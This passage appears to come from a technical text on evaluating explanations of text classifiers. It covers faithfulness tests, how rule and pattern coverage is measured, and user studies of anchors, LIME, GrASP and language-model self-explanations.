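The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Changing just the baseline of integrated gradients for BERT, from the mask to padding, also lowered the score for the ordered pair from 0.71 to 0.14. A method that works on one classifier therefore needs to be checked again on another, and a method that finds single words may miss combinations.

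Even a perfect score on the ordered pair doesn't show that the order matters, since A and B are highlighted for both labels. A sequential pattern could show the order. Bastings and colleagues tested only token scores, but the same design would suit mined patterns. A researcher could plant an ordered pair, run GrASP on the classifier's predictions and check whether it finds the pair. GrASP might well fail, because its greedy search can miss a pair whose tokens don't predict the label individually.

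Ordered shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it includes a rating such as "3 out of 10". The same four tokens are not a rating if they appear in another order or far apart.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the models are small by current standards. The shortcuts were also perfectly reliable, unlike most natural cues, so a method that finds a planted token may overlook a word that only slightly raises the probability of spam.

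### Results on current language models

Researchers still use removal tests on larger models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested explanations of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by removing the most important parts of the input. On two question-answering datasets, its method beat the simpler alternative by an average of 11% for the two 8-billion-parameter models, and did better in all 40 comparisons. The paper presents this as evidence that the method better captures the models' causal reasoning.

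*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests that mask or edit the input are unreliable for language models. A model may keep its answer after we mask the relevant words because it learned the answer in training, so a good explanation would appear unfaithful. Edited inputs, particularly those written by another language model, can also contain hidden regularities that the model reacts to.

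*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) encountered the first of these problems. It adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to sentences that a model writes, and found that comprehensiveness was limited for every method because models can fill in missing information from memory. Text classifiers built on such models could do the same. The SMS spam collection is public, so a model may have seen the SiPix message in training and could recognise it as spam even without "SiPix".

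Researchers can avoid editing texts by changing the model's internal features directly and observing the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features and compared the effects with the features' SHAP scores. The scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and no significant correlation with whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The study tested internal features rather than tokens, so it doesn't show that SHAP scores for words are equally poor, but it does give a reason not to treat a score as a measured effect.

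### What degree of faithfulness is enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree but leave open how to measure it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one way, defining faithfulness relative to a set of edits and a tolerance. An explanation is faithful if it predicts the effect of each edit to within that tolerance. The definition also requires that the model's training covered edits of this kind, which answers the objection of Hase and colleagues. A claim that a pattern is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the edits and the tolerance.

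A pattern can be useful without being causal. A mail provider can use the pattern in the opening example to predict that the classifier will flag about 95% of matching messages, and so estimate how many complaints to expect. But the estimate depends on senders continuing to write "free" alongside the pattern. If only 20 of next month's 100 matches contain the word, the precision will fall to 20%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

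Debugging needs more than this. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags "Great news, the Patels are coming, feel free to join". The message matches the pattern, so a developer who trusts the pattern might collect harmless messages with good news about named people and retrain the classifier on them. These messages would not help correct the mistake unless they also contained "free". The pattern could still be a useful starting point, because anyone who reads the 100 messages it matches will probably soon notice "free".

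An auditor needs only the flag rates to find out whether a classifier flags one group's messages more often than another's, but needs the edit tests to find out whether it uses the group's dialect as a reason. If messages in some dialect get flagged twice as often, that is a disparity whichever words cause it, and a pattern that only predicts the classifier's decisions can be a good way to find it.

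Good explanation scores can't replace either kind of audit. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict which human rights articles a court case involves. They then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty didn't reduce the disparities between groups or change the classifier's performance, but it made the sufficiency of SHAP explanations worse with all five random seeds. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the stereotype content wasn't the cause. An auditor who judged the classifier's fairness by its explanations would have wrongly concluded that its fairness had changed.

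### A procedure for one pattern and one classifier

The following steps test whether a pattern is a reason for a label, using the SiPix pattern and the label "spam" as the example.

1. Write down the claim and what would refute it. For example, breaking the pattern should remove the label from at least half of the flagged messages that match. Choosing the threshold afterwards makes it too easy to pass.

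2. Collect about 100 matching messages that the classifier flags, from the inbox where it runs. Include those it flags by mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that gold labels should play no part in testing faithfulness, because wrong predictions need explaining too.

3. Break each requirement separately, with the smallest edit that leaves a normal message. A language model can do the editing. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives a prompt that asks for a change to one concept and nothing else, then asks whether the result is coherent. Compare the two versions word by word to make sure that nothing else changed, and check that the pattern no longer matches.

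4. Make control edits. Change the same number of words elsewhere in each message, and have the editor rewrite some messages without changing their meaning. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a control of the latter kind for edited images. If mere rewriting changes 10% of the labels, a break rate of 12% means very little.

5. Keep the pattern and change its words. For each position, try about 20 substitutes from other matching messages, and a few words that lack the required attribute. If most of the qualifying substitutes lose the label, replace the attribute with a narrower one and start again.

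6. Insert the matched phrase into messages that the classifier doesn't flag. "See you at the gym" might become "You are awarded a SiPix! See you at the gym". This tests whether the pattern is enough for the label without reducing a message to a fragment. Insert a harmless phrase of the same length as a control.

7. If inserting the pattern produces the label but breaking it doesn't remove the label, look for a second cue. Remove other likely words, such as those with the highest attribution scores, from the messages with the broken pattern. For the classifier that accepts either condition, this step would find "free". An anchor may also suggest candidates, but its guarantee covers only altered copies of one message.

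8. Report the counts for each kind of edit, with their uncertainty. If breaking the pattern changes none of 95 labels, the true break rate for such messages could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. Repeat the test whenever someone retrains the classifier, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

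## Texts that no pattern covers and texts that many cover

A pattern can pass every test in the last section and still explain only a few of a classifier's labels. Some texts match no pattern on the list, and others match dozens. Papers on explanations usually report how widely a rule applies as a single figure, its coverage, but they compute it in ways that give very different results.

### Four coverage figures for one rule

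Rule C labels a message spam if it contains "free" and "call". Suppose the classifier flags 500 of 1,000 training messages, and C matches 108 of the flagged messages and 12 of the others. The library by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues would report a coverage of 12%, the share of training texts that C matches.

Lopardo and colleagues also count real texts, so their figure depends on the corpus. In an inbox where the classifier flags 10% of messages, C would cover $0.1 \times 21.6\% + 0.9 \times 2.4\% \approx 4.3\%$ of them.

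Ribeiro and colleagues formally define coverage as the share of altered copies of one message that contain the anchor. If the program replaces each word with probability one half, and "free" and "call" occur once each, 25% of the copies contain both. Any other pair of words that occur once each would also get 25%, however rare the words are, so this figure doesn't show how many real messages the rule applies to. In the paper's experiments with simulated users, coverage is instead a share of the test set, and in its study with real users, it is the share of cases that people felt confident enough to predict.

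*ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), a framework for summarising attribution scores, measures coverage by counting word positions. If every message has 20 words and C concerns two of them in each message it matches, C covers $12\% \times 2/20 = 1.2\%$ of the word positions in the training collection.

| What the figure counts | Coverage of rule C |
|---|---|
| Training texts | 12% |
| Messages in the inbox | 4.3% |
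| Altered copies of one message | 25% |
| Word positions in the training texts | 1.2% |

A user who reads "coverage: 25%" may expect the rule to explain a quarter of the messages in their inbox, but it applies to about one in 23.

### Labels without a pattern

A longer list of patterns would cover some of the unmatched texts, such as those with a telltale word that is too rare for GrASP's alphabet. It wouldn't help when the evidence consists of many weak cues. Suppose a classifier flags a message if its cues add up to more than 5.8, and a message matches 22 patterns that contribute 0.3 each. The total is 6.6, so the classifier flags the message with a spam probability of 69%. Any one of these patterns alone would raise the probability from 0.3% to 0.4%, and removing any one would leave the label unchanged, so none of them would be a good explanation by itself.

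The threshold of 5.8 comes from the spam classifier of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, and their data look rather like this example. They report an average of 35.98 arguments for correctly flagged spam and 6.66 for correctly passed messages. These counts include the default argument, which every message has, so the numbers of matched patterns are lower by one:

| Messages | Number | Patterns for spam | Patterns against spam | All patterns |
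|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, flagged | 115 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 35.0 |
| Not spam, flagged | 5 | 20.4 | 14.6 | 35.0 |
| Spam, passed | 23 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| Not spam, passed | 972 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

A typical flagged message matches about a third of the classifier's 100 patterns, including a dozen that count against the label. Correctly passed messages match more patterns for spam than against it. A program could still find about two patterns per message to justify "not spam", but most of these messages would have received that label by default without them. The classifier passed 995 of the 1,115 messages, so the main explanation for 89% of its labels is that it found too little evidence of spam. The spam it missed lies between the flagged and correctly passed messages, with some evidence of spam but not enough to be flagged.

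A text can also lack a pattern because its meaning depends on words that are far apart. An example is the hotel review "The brochure mentions friendly staff, spotless rooms and a great breakfast. We stayed four nights in August and saw none of it." A good classifier should label it negative. But "none" comes eleven tokens after "great", and a GrASP match must by default fit within ten tokens, so no pattern can connect them. Patterns that require a positive word match three times. A program that displays patterns for this review could show only positive patterns or no pattern, and showing no pattern is better. A wider window would let a pattern connect the two words, but would also let many unrelated words match.

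A program therefore needs at least two messages for texts without a suitable pattern. "The classifier found too little evidence of spam" explains a default label, while "No pattern on the list explains this label" means only that the program has no explanation to give.

### How much several rules cover together

Suppose rule D covers 100 of the 1,000 training messages and shares 60 of them with C. Adding the two coverage figures gives 22%, but this counts the shared messages twice. Together the rules cover

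$$|C \cup D| = |C| + |D| - |C \cap D| = 120 + 100 - 60 = 160$$

messages, or 16%. The other 840 get no explanation.

Precision is harder to combine, because two rules together can be more or less precise than either alone. C has a precision of 90% for predicted spam, with 12 exceptions. Suppose D's precision is also 90%, with 10 exceptions. If all of D's exceptions are also exceptions to C, the two rules together have 12 exceptions among 160 messages and a precision of 92.5%. If they share no exceptions, they have 22 together and a precision of 86%.

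D also covers only 40 messages that C doesn't. If all ten of D's exceptions are among these 40, D is correct for just 75% of the messages where it is the only explanation available, though a display would still show 90% next to D.

Because of such overlaps, the rule with the largest coverage isn't always the best one to add. Suppose rule E covers 70 messages, 10 of which C also covers. C and E together cover 180 messages, while C and D together cover 160. Ribeiro and colleagues account for overlap when choosing which anchors to show someone who wants an overview of a classifier. Their program repeatedly adds the anchor that covers the most validation cases not yet covered. By a standard result, the anchors chosen this way cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of the same size.

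Anchors were also tested on tables of data, including one for predicting whether released prisoners will be arrested again. For a classifier made of boosted trees, the average anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases, while ten selected anchors together covered about 50%, leaving about half the cases with no anchor in the set. Ten average anchors could cover at most 48% without overlap, so the selected ones must have been broader than average.

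An anchor's coverage also depends on the classifier. On the same data, the average anchor covered 6.8% of cases for a logistic regression but only 1.1% for a neural network. Covering most of a complex classifier's behaviour with short, precise rules may therefore take far more rules than anyone would read. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't run this experiment on text, where anchors require exact words and are unlikely to cover many cases.

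### When several patterns match

If a program shows only one pattern per message, it has to choose between C and D for each of the 60 messages that match both. It might choose the pattern with higher precision, higher information gain, a larger weight in the classifier or more specific conditions. All of these criteria are defensible, and they can lead to different explanations for the same label.

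The choice also affects what users learn about the classifier in general. If the program always prefers C, users see C as the reason for 120 messages and D for 40. They may conclude that C is three times as common, although the true counts are 120 and 100.

The GrASP library avoids the choice when it displays training examples. It colours a word green if only patterns for the positive class match it, red if only patterns for the negative class do, and purple if both do. Clicking a word lists its patterns. This works well for someone exploring a dataset, but a spam message with 35 matches would be hard to read, and the colours don't show which patterns outweigh the others. Weighing patterns against each other requires a model such as the logistic regression behind AXPLR.

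Rules for opposite labels can overlap only so much if both are precise. Every message that matches both is an exception to one of them, so with precisions $p_1$ and $p_2$ and two possible labels,

$$|R_1 \cap R_2| \le (1-p_1)|R_1| + (1-p_2)|R_2|.$$

If C predicted "spam" and D predicted "not spam", each with 90% precision, they could share at most $12 + 10 = 22$ messages. At 95% precision, the limit would be 11.

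Ribeiro and colleagues expect conflicts between anchors to be rare for a similar reason, and because their selection procedure favours anchors with little overlap. But the limit above holds only if both precision figures come from the same texts, and two anchors from different texts have no altered copies in common. The anchors' precision therefore doesn't limit how often they conflict in an inbox, so the conflicts are worth counting on real messages.

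### What an average hides

Suppose a set of rules agrees with the classifier on 900 of 1,000 texts:

| Texts | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Long | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall figure is accurate but of little use to someone with a long text, because the rules do hardly better than a coin toss on long texts. The figure also depends on how many of the texts are long. If half were, the same rules would have a fidelity of 74%.

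Coverage can make this problem harder to notice, because a long text gives a pattern more chances to match by accident. Suppose a pattern has an independent 1% chance of matching at each word. It would then match about 10% of texts with 11 words and 74% of texts with 133 words, the average lengths of the restaurant and Yelp reviews used to study anchors. Nearly all the long texts would have some pattern to display, but their explanations would be the least reliable.

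Reporting coverage and fidelity separately for each group solves part of the problem. The groups might be short and long texts, flagged and passed messages, or messages in different dialects. Figures for small groups are uncertain. For example, 54 agreements out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 64%, though even the top of that range is well below 94%. Someone who checks dozens of groups should expect a few to look bad by chance, and should test those again on new texts.

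### Precision, coverage and new texts

Adding a condition to a rule cannot increase its coverage but usually raises its precision, as Yu and colleagues note for anchors. In the sausage example, however, requiring the word "nothing" lowered the precision for the positive label.

A rule set needs more patterns when each one is more precise. The final pattern in the POTATO example had a recall of only 21.9%, so finding all the relevant sentences would take at least five such patterns, and more if they overlapped.

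The opposite mistake is to apply a narrow explanation too widely. Ribeiro and colleagues call this unclear coverage. In their example, LIME gives "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad". A user might then expect "not" to favour the positive label elsewhere, but it doesn't in a sentence with "not good".

In an experiment on three tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier, simulated users applied the explanation of one case to every case in the test set. With LIME, their predictions were correct 66% to 81% of the time. With anchors, they made a prediction only when the anchor's conditions held, and were correct 93% to 99.7% of the time.

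The comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage because LIME was never meant to apply to every case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also simulated users who ignored LIME's weaker predictions, with a cutoff chosen to match the precision of anchors. These users sometimes covered more cases than users with anchors and sometimes fewer. But finding the cutoff required looking at the test set, and it varied from 67% to 91%, so real users would have been unlikely to guess it.

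The good results for anchors may not carry over to text either. For tables, the program made altered copies of a row by keeping the anchor's values and taking the other values from a real case, so the copies resembled the test set. Altered copies of a message are much less like the other messages that contain the same words, so one should measure a text anchor's precision again on real texts before reusing the anchor as a general rule.

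### Stating where a rule holds

ExSum requires people to state their generalisations about a model precisely enough to test. Zhou and colleagues start with a sentence that a fine-tuned RoBERTa model correctly labels positive. The word "memorable" has a SHAP score of 0.48, and "for" has -0.02. Scores from one sentence are not enough to conclude that the model generally relies on strongly positive words and ignores function words.

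An ExSum rule has two parts. One specifies which words the rule applies to, and the other gives a range for their scores. The first conclusion becomes the rule that any word with a more positive sentiment rating than "memorable" has a SHAP score between 0.479 and 1. Three figures describe its quality:

- Coverage is the share of word positions to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those positions whose score falls within the range.
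- Sharpness is, roughly, the share of all scores in the data that fall outside the range. A narrow range that few words would satisfy by chance is sharp.

The rule covers 1.6% of word positions, and its validity is only 3.1%. Widening the range helps, but makes the rule much less informative:

| Range of SHAP scores | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| -0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

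The wider rule means little more than that strongly positive words rarely have negative scores, and about 71% of all words would satisfy it. The conclusion about function words is also weak. Only 64% of their scores lie between -0.05 and 0.05, so over a third of them have a noticeable effect.

Like patterns, ExSum rules can overlap. When two rules cover the same word, users can give one precedence or require the score to fall within both rules' ranges. For example, if verbs have scores from -0.4 to 0.4 and strongly positive words from 0.3 to 1, a strongly positive verb should score between 0.3 and 0.4. If the ranges don't overlap, no score can satisfy both rules. Zhou and colleagues never found it preferable to combine ranges this way in their case studies.

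To build a set of rules, a user looks for words that no rule covers or whose scores fall outside the predicted range, then adds or adjusts rules. A final catch-all rule can cover the remaining words and bring coverage to 100%, so coverage alone is easy to inflate. A catch-all with the range -1 to 1 would always be valid but have a sharpness of about zero. In "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" is nearly neutral by its sentiment rating but has a SHAP score of -0.82. A catch-all for neutral words needs a range wide enough to include such scores, or it will be wrong about them.

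For sentiment, Zhou and colleagues wrote and tuned their rules on 300 sentences and tested them on 1,910 others. The same precaution would suit pattern lists. One could write an ExSum rule for a pattern, such as "tokens that match the SiPix pattern have positive scores for spam". But such rules summarise SHAP scores, so any errors in the scores carry over to the rules.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) sets a stricter requirement for explaining credit decisions: a rule for one applicant must not apply to anyone in the dataset for whom the model predicts the opposite. It measures a rule's coverage by its support, the number of people the rule applies to. In the spam example, C would be inadmissible because of its 12 exceptions. The limit on overlap between two admissible rules for opposite labels would be zero, so they could never apply to the same case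 in the dataset.

A rule with no exceptions so far can still fail on new cases. If a rule chosen in advance holds for all 20 cases it covers, its true exception rate could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. The rate could be even higher if a program found the rule by searching through many rules for one without exceptions. This is a good reason to trust rules more when they cover more cases.

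More recent methods differ in how they handle texts that fit no precise rule. The rules that Gao and colleagues fitted to language models in 2026 assign a label to every text, so difficult texts appear as cases where that label differs from the classifier's. MAnchors, also from 2026, stores broad rules but uses them only as starting points for later explanations, not as an overview of the classifier.

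## How people read pattern explanations

Readers can draw false conclusions about the classifier even when a program reports a pattern's precision correctly. Their conclusions depend partly on how the program displays the pattern.

### What the GrASP tool displays

The GrASP library includes a web tool for exploring patterns. Few people can read `[[HYPERNYM:communication.n.02], [POS:NUM]]`, so a function uses fixed templates to translate it into English as "A type of communication (n), closely followed by a number". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues consider this translation very important for making explanations accessible to non-experts.

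The translation loses some information. The code `communication.n.02` refers to one particular sense of the noun, which the English version doesn't specify. "Closely followed" also leaves out the length of the window, which is four tokens in this example but could be ten.

One page of the tool lists every pattern with its statistics. Clicking a pattern opens a page of the training texts it matches, both positive and negative, with the matched words highlighted. Users can also start from a page that shows the training texts with their matched words in colour. Each text has its own page with all the patterns that match it.

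The page for a pattern is hard to misread, because it shows the harmless messages that match as well as the spam. The page for an example is easier to misread. It shows a spam message with the patterns that indicate spam, and most people would conclude that the message is spam because of those patterns. The paper encourages this reading by using "because" when it describes the SiPix message, but the tool has shown only that the pattern matches a message that annotators labelled spam.

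A display in an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni contains a stronger claim: "The AI also predicts truthful due to the following evidence". This classifier adds up word scores, so "due to" is defensible for words that raised the score for "truthful", such as "helpful". But the list under the sentence also includes "chicago" and "my", which counted against that label.

### Do people agree with the scores?

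In the same paper, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether AXPLR's scores, which adjust each pattern's weight for overlapping patterns, agree with human judgement better than a flat list of weights does. They took 500 clothing reviews and 500 SMS messages that the classifier had labelled with a probability above 0.9. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the evidence from "definitely positive" (2) to "definitely negative" (-2) or, for the messages, from spam to not spam. Each question gave either a pattern in English, up to five phrases that the pattern matches, or a single matched phrase. Five people answered each question.

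These are the correlations between the explanations' scores and the average ratings for clothing reviews:

| | Pattern in English | Sample phrases | Matched phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 0.503 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| AXPLR, top-down, shallow | 0.632 | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| AXPLR, bottom-up, shallow | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.634 |
| Agreement among raters (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.210 | 0.297 | 0.358 |

The shallow versions score only the patterns that act directly on the default argument, but their advantage didn't come from leaving out patterns that people find odd. When the patterns in the top-down version had their original weights, the correlation with ratings of matched phrases was only 0.487.

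People's ratings agreed less with the scores when they saw a pattern described in English than when they saw phrases it matched. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend showing some matched phrases with each pattern.

The raters agreed only weakly, as measured by kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For spam, kappa was only 0.001 to 0.118, probably because words such as "call", "win" and "mobile" are hard to judge without the rest of the message. The correlation of 0.687 between one set of scores and the ratings of translated spam patterns means little, because the kappa for those ratings was 0.001.

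Even the clothing results measure only plausibility, because nobody asked the workers what the classifier would do with a phrase. The top-down version did best, although it still ranks "better" above "hot sausages" in the sausage sentence.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

A second experiment tested whether explanations help people with a difficult task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In an earlier study, people got this right only about 55% of the time. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recruited 100 people and gave each person one of four kinds of explanation. Three were the flat list, shallow bottom-up AXPLR and deep bottom-up AXPLR. The fourth highlighted single words from a support vector machine (SVM), another simple classifier.

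Participants first judged ten reviews. They then went through a tutorial of ten other reviews, with the correct answer, the classifier's prediction and an explanation for each. Finally, they judged the original ten reviews twice more, first without help and then with the explanations but not the predictions. They earned two dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer. The average scores out of ten were:

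| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial | With explanations | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words (SVM) | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Flat list | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, shallow | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, deep | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The tutorial alone didn't significantly improve the scores, but seeing explanations during the test did. The methods didn't differ significantly from each other, but with only 25 people per method, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of less than about one point.

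Participants may have improved simply because the explanations gave away the predictions. The highlighting used one colour for each label, and one participant who scored eight said a review was deceptive "If it has more red than green". No group saw the predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much the patterns helped. Some participants did pick up patterns, such as "my" and "I" close together or repeated mentions of the city. Nobody in the deep AXPLR group mentioned the extra patterns they could expand.

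Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that AXPLR had no advantage here because people can apply a useful pattern without knowing why it works. This seems plausible, but the experiment measured how well people judged reviews, not how well they understood the classifier.

### Predicting the classifier: the 2018 anchors study

A more direct test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the classifier will do. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted classifiers' outputs on two tables of data, one about people's incomes and one about released prisoners, and how another system would answer questions about photographs. None of the tasks involved text classification.

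For the tables, students looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation and then a second, both from the same method, either LIME or anchors. After each stage, they predicted the classifier's output for ten new cases. The researchers told them to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. For each photograph, the students predicted answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations.

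Each cell below gives the precision of the students' predictions, followed by the share of cases they answered, in percent:

| | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 54.8 / 79.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 100.0 / 43.1 |
| Income, two explanations | | 89.9 / 78.5 | 87.4 / 62.3 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 83.1 / 63.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 97.8 / 24.6 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | | 72.9 / 63.1 | 95.8 / 45.4 |
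| First photograph | 61.5 / 39.8 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 93.0 / 31.9 |
| Second photograph | 68.4 / 30.8 | 76.3 / 54.2 | 98.9 / 27.3 |

Students with anchors were right in at least 87% of their predictions, and usually in well over 90%. They were also faster. With one explanation of the income classifier, they took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 28.5 seconds for students with LIME.

But students with anchors made predictions for far fewer cases. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives roughly the share of all cases that students predicted correctly, which was higher with LIME in all six comparisons. For the first photograph, it was 41% with LIME and 30% with anchors. However, students with LIME were also wrong on about 30% of the questions, compared with 2% for those with anchors. So the better explanation depends on whether a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

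### Testing explanations of text

A second study, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), isolated the effect of explanations more carefully. It tested 32 undergraduates on sentences from film reviews and on census data about income. Some took part twice, giving 39 tests and 2,166 responses in total. The study compared five methods: LIME, anchors, one that showed the most similar "prototype" the model had learned, one that showed edits that would change the label, and a composite of the other four.

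The study used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

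On text, students predicted the model correctly 62.7% of the time before seeing explanations. The changes afterwards, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Method | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Edits that change the label | -1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
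| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data had a significant effect. When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the same responses by kind of test, the prototypes significantly improved counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, and we would expect about one by chance. The study doesn't show that anchors are useless for text, because its wide intervals are compatible with a gain of 11 points or a loss of nearly 8.

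An anchor can fail to help readers predict the label of a new sentence. In one example, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Students had to predict the label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. The anchor did not apply to this sentence because it does not contain "bittersweet". Across the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 students gave the right answer after seeing their explanations.

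### Why the two studies disagree

Ribeiro and colleagues found a large advantage for anchors over LIME, while Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from anchors. This difference can't be due only to the kind of data, because both studies used census data about income, and Hase and Bansal found that LIME did better than anchors on that data too.

The most important difference is probably that Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case. People can see from an anchor when it applies, which helps them a lot if they can skip the other cases but little if they can't. If the students in the 2018 study had also been forced to answer, and had guessed right half the time on the cases they skipped, the figures above imply that anchors would have done better in two of the four comparisons on tabular data and LIME in the other two. For example, with one explanation of the income classifier, anchors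 would have scored about 72% and LIME 66%, but with two explanations, anchors would have scored 73% and LIME 81%.

Hase and Bansal also chose their cases so that the model was right on half of them. Their income model was 83% accurate, so someone who knew the true answers but nothing about the model could have predicted its output 83% of the time on ordinary cases, but only half the time on the balanced ones. Balancing the cases makes the test a better measure of understanding, but a less direct measure of how explanations would help with an ordinary inbox.

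Memory may have mattered too. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal's students saw 16 explanations and couldn't look back at them while predicting. Some found them hard to remember. The students in the 2018 study had only one or two explanations to apply.

For a spam filter, the right test depends on the user's job. The setup of the 2018 study is closer to the work of a moderator who can pass uncertain messages to a colleague, while the 2020 study is closer to the work of one who has to decide on every message.

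### Recent studies of people and language models

Researchers still use such tests, though not always with these safeguards. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had participants predict a model's labels for 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without explanations and then with them. But each explanation was for the text being labelled and showed how much each concept contributed to the labels, so it could reveal the model's answer. The models were also right on 80% to 90% of these texts, so participants could usually predict the model's label by working out the correct one.

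Much of the recent work is about explanations that language models write for their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses counterfactual simulation to compare such explanations with attribution scores put into words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and language models a yes/no question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, such as "Do all birds fly?" followed by "Do some birds fly?". Explanations helped both groups predict the model's answer to the follow-up. With explanations, the accuracy of a weaker model acting as judge rose by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger judge was already more accurate without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The size of the benefit also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions.

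*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) reports a larger test of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was given short descriptions based on rows of data, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and asked for a yes/no judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases.

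Because there is less room to improve when the predictions are already good, the researchers report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, explanations have removed 6 of 20 percentage points of error, so the normalised gain is 30%. The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

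*ALMANACS* (2023), an earlier benchmark, points out that an explanation can help with prediction even if the method that produced it has no access to the model's internals, so better prediction alone doesn't show that the explanations reveal how the models reach their answers. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Claude 4.5 from 30.2% to 28.0%. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, so they seem to contain some extra information. But 88% to 95% of the gain was available from a model that could see only the question and the answer.

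The same control would be useful for token patterns. If patterns mined from gold labels help people predict a classifier's decisions as much as patterns mined from its predictions do, people have probably learned about spam in general and not about this classifier.

These results are limited evidence about pattern explanations because the main tests used tabular data, the explanations were free text, and no people took part. The explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. For instance, GPT-5.2 attributed its choice not to swerve in a traffic dilemma to a principle of avoiding active measures, but chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

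### Liking an explanation, predicting the model and noticing its errors

People can rate an explanation highly even when it does little to help them predict the classifier's output. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its prediction. On text, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.78, although it raised the accuracy of students' predictions by only one percentage point. The study found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly made better predictions. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

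In the anchors study, people's preferences matched their results more closely. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) studies how the quality of explanations affects people. Participants predicted how a classifier would label graphs of data over time, using heatmaps that overlapped the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers collected ratings separately to check whether people who saw worse heatmaps also rated them lower.

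Predicting a classifier's label is also different from noticing when the label is wrong. Someone who knows that a classifier flags every message containing "free" as spam can predict that it will flag "feel free to join us". To notice the mistake, they also have to read the message and judge that it isn't spam. An explanation may even make this harder, because a highlighted phrase that often occurs in spam gives the reader a reason to accept the label even when it is wrong.

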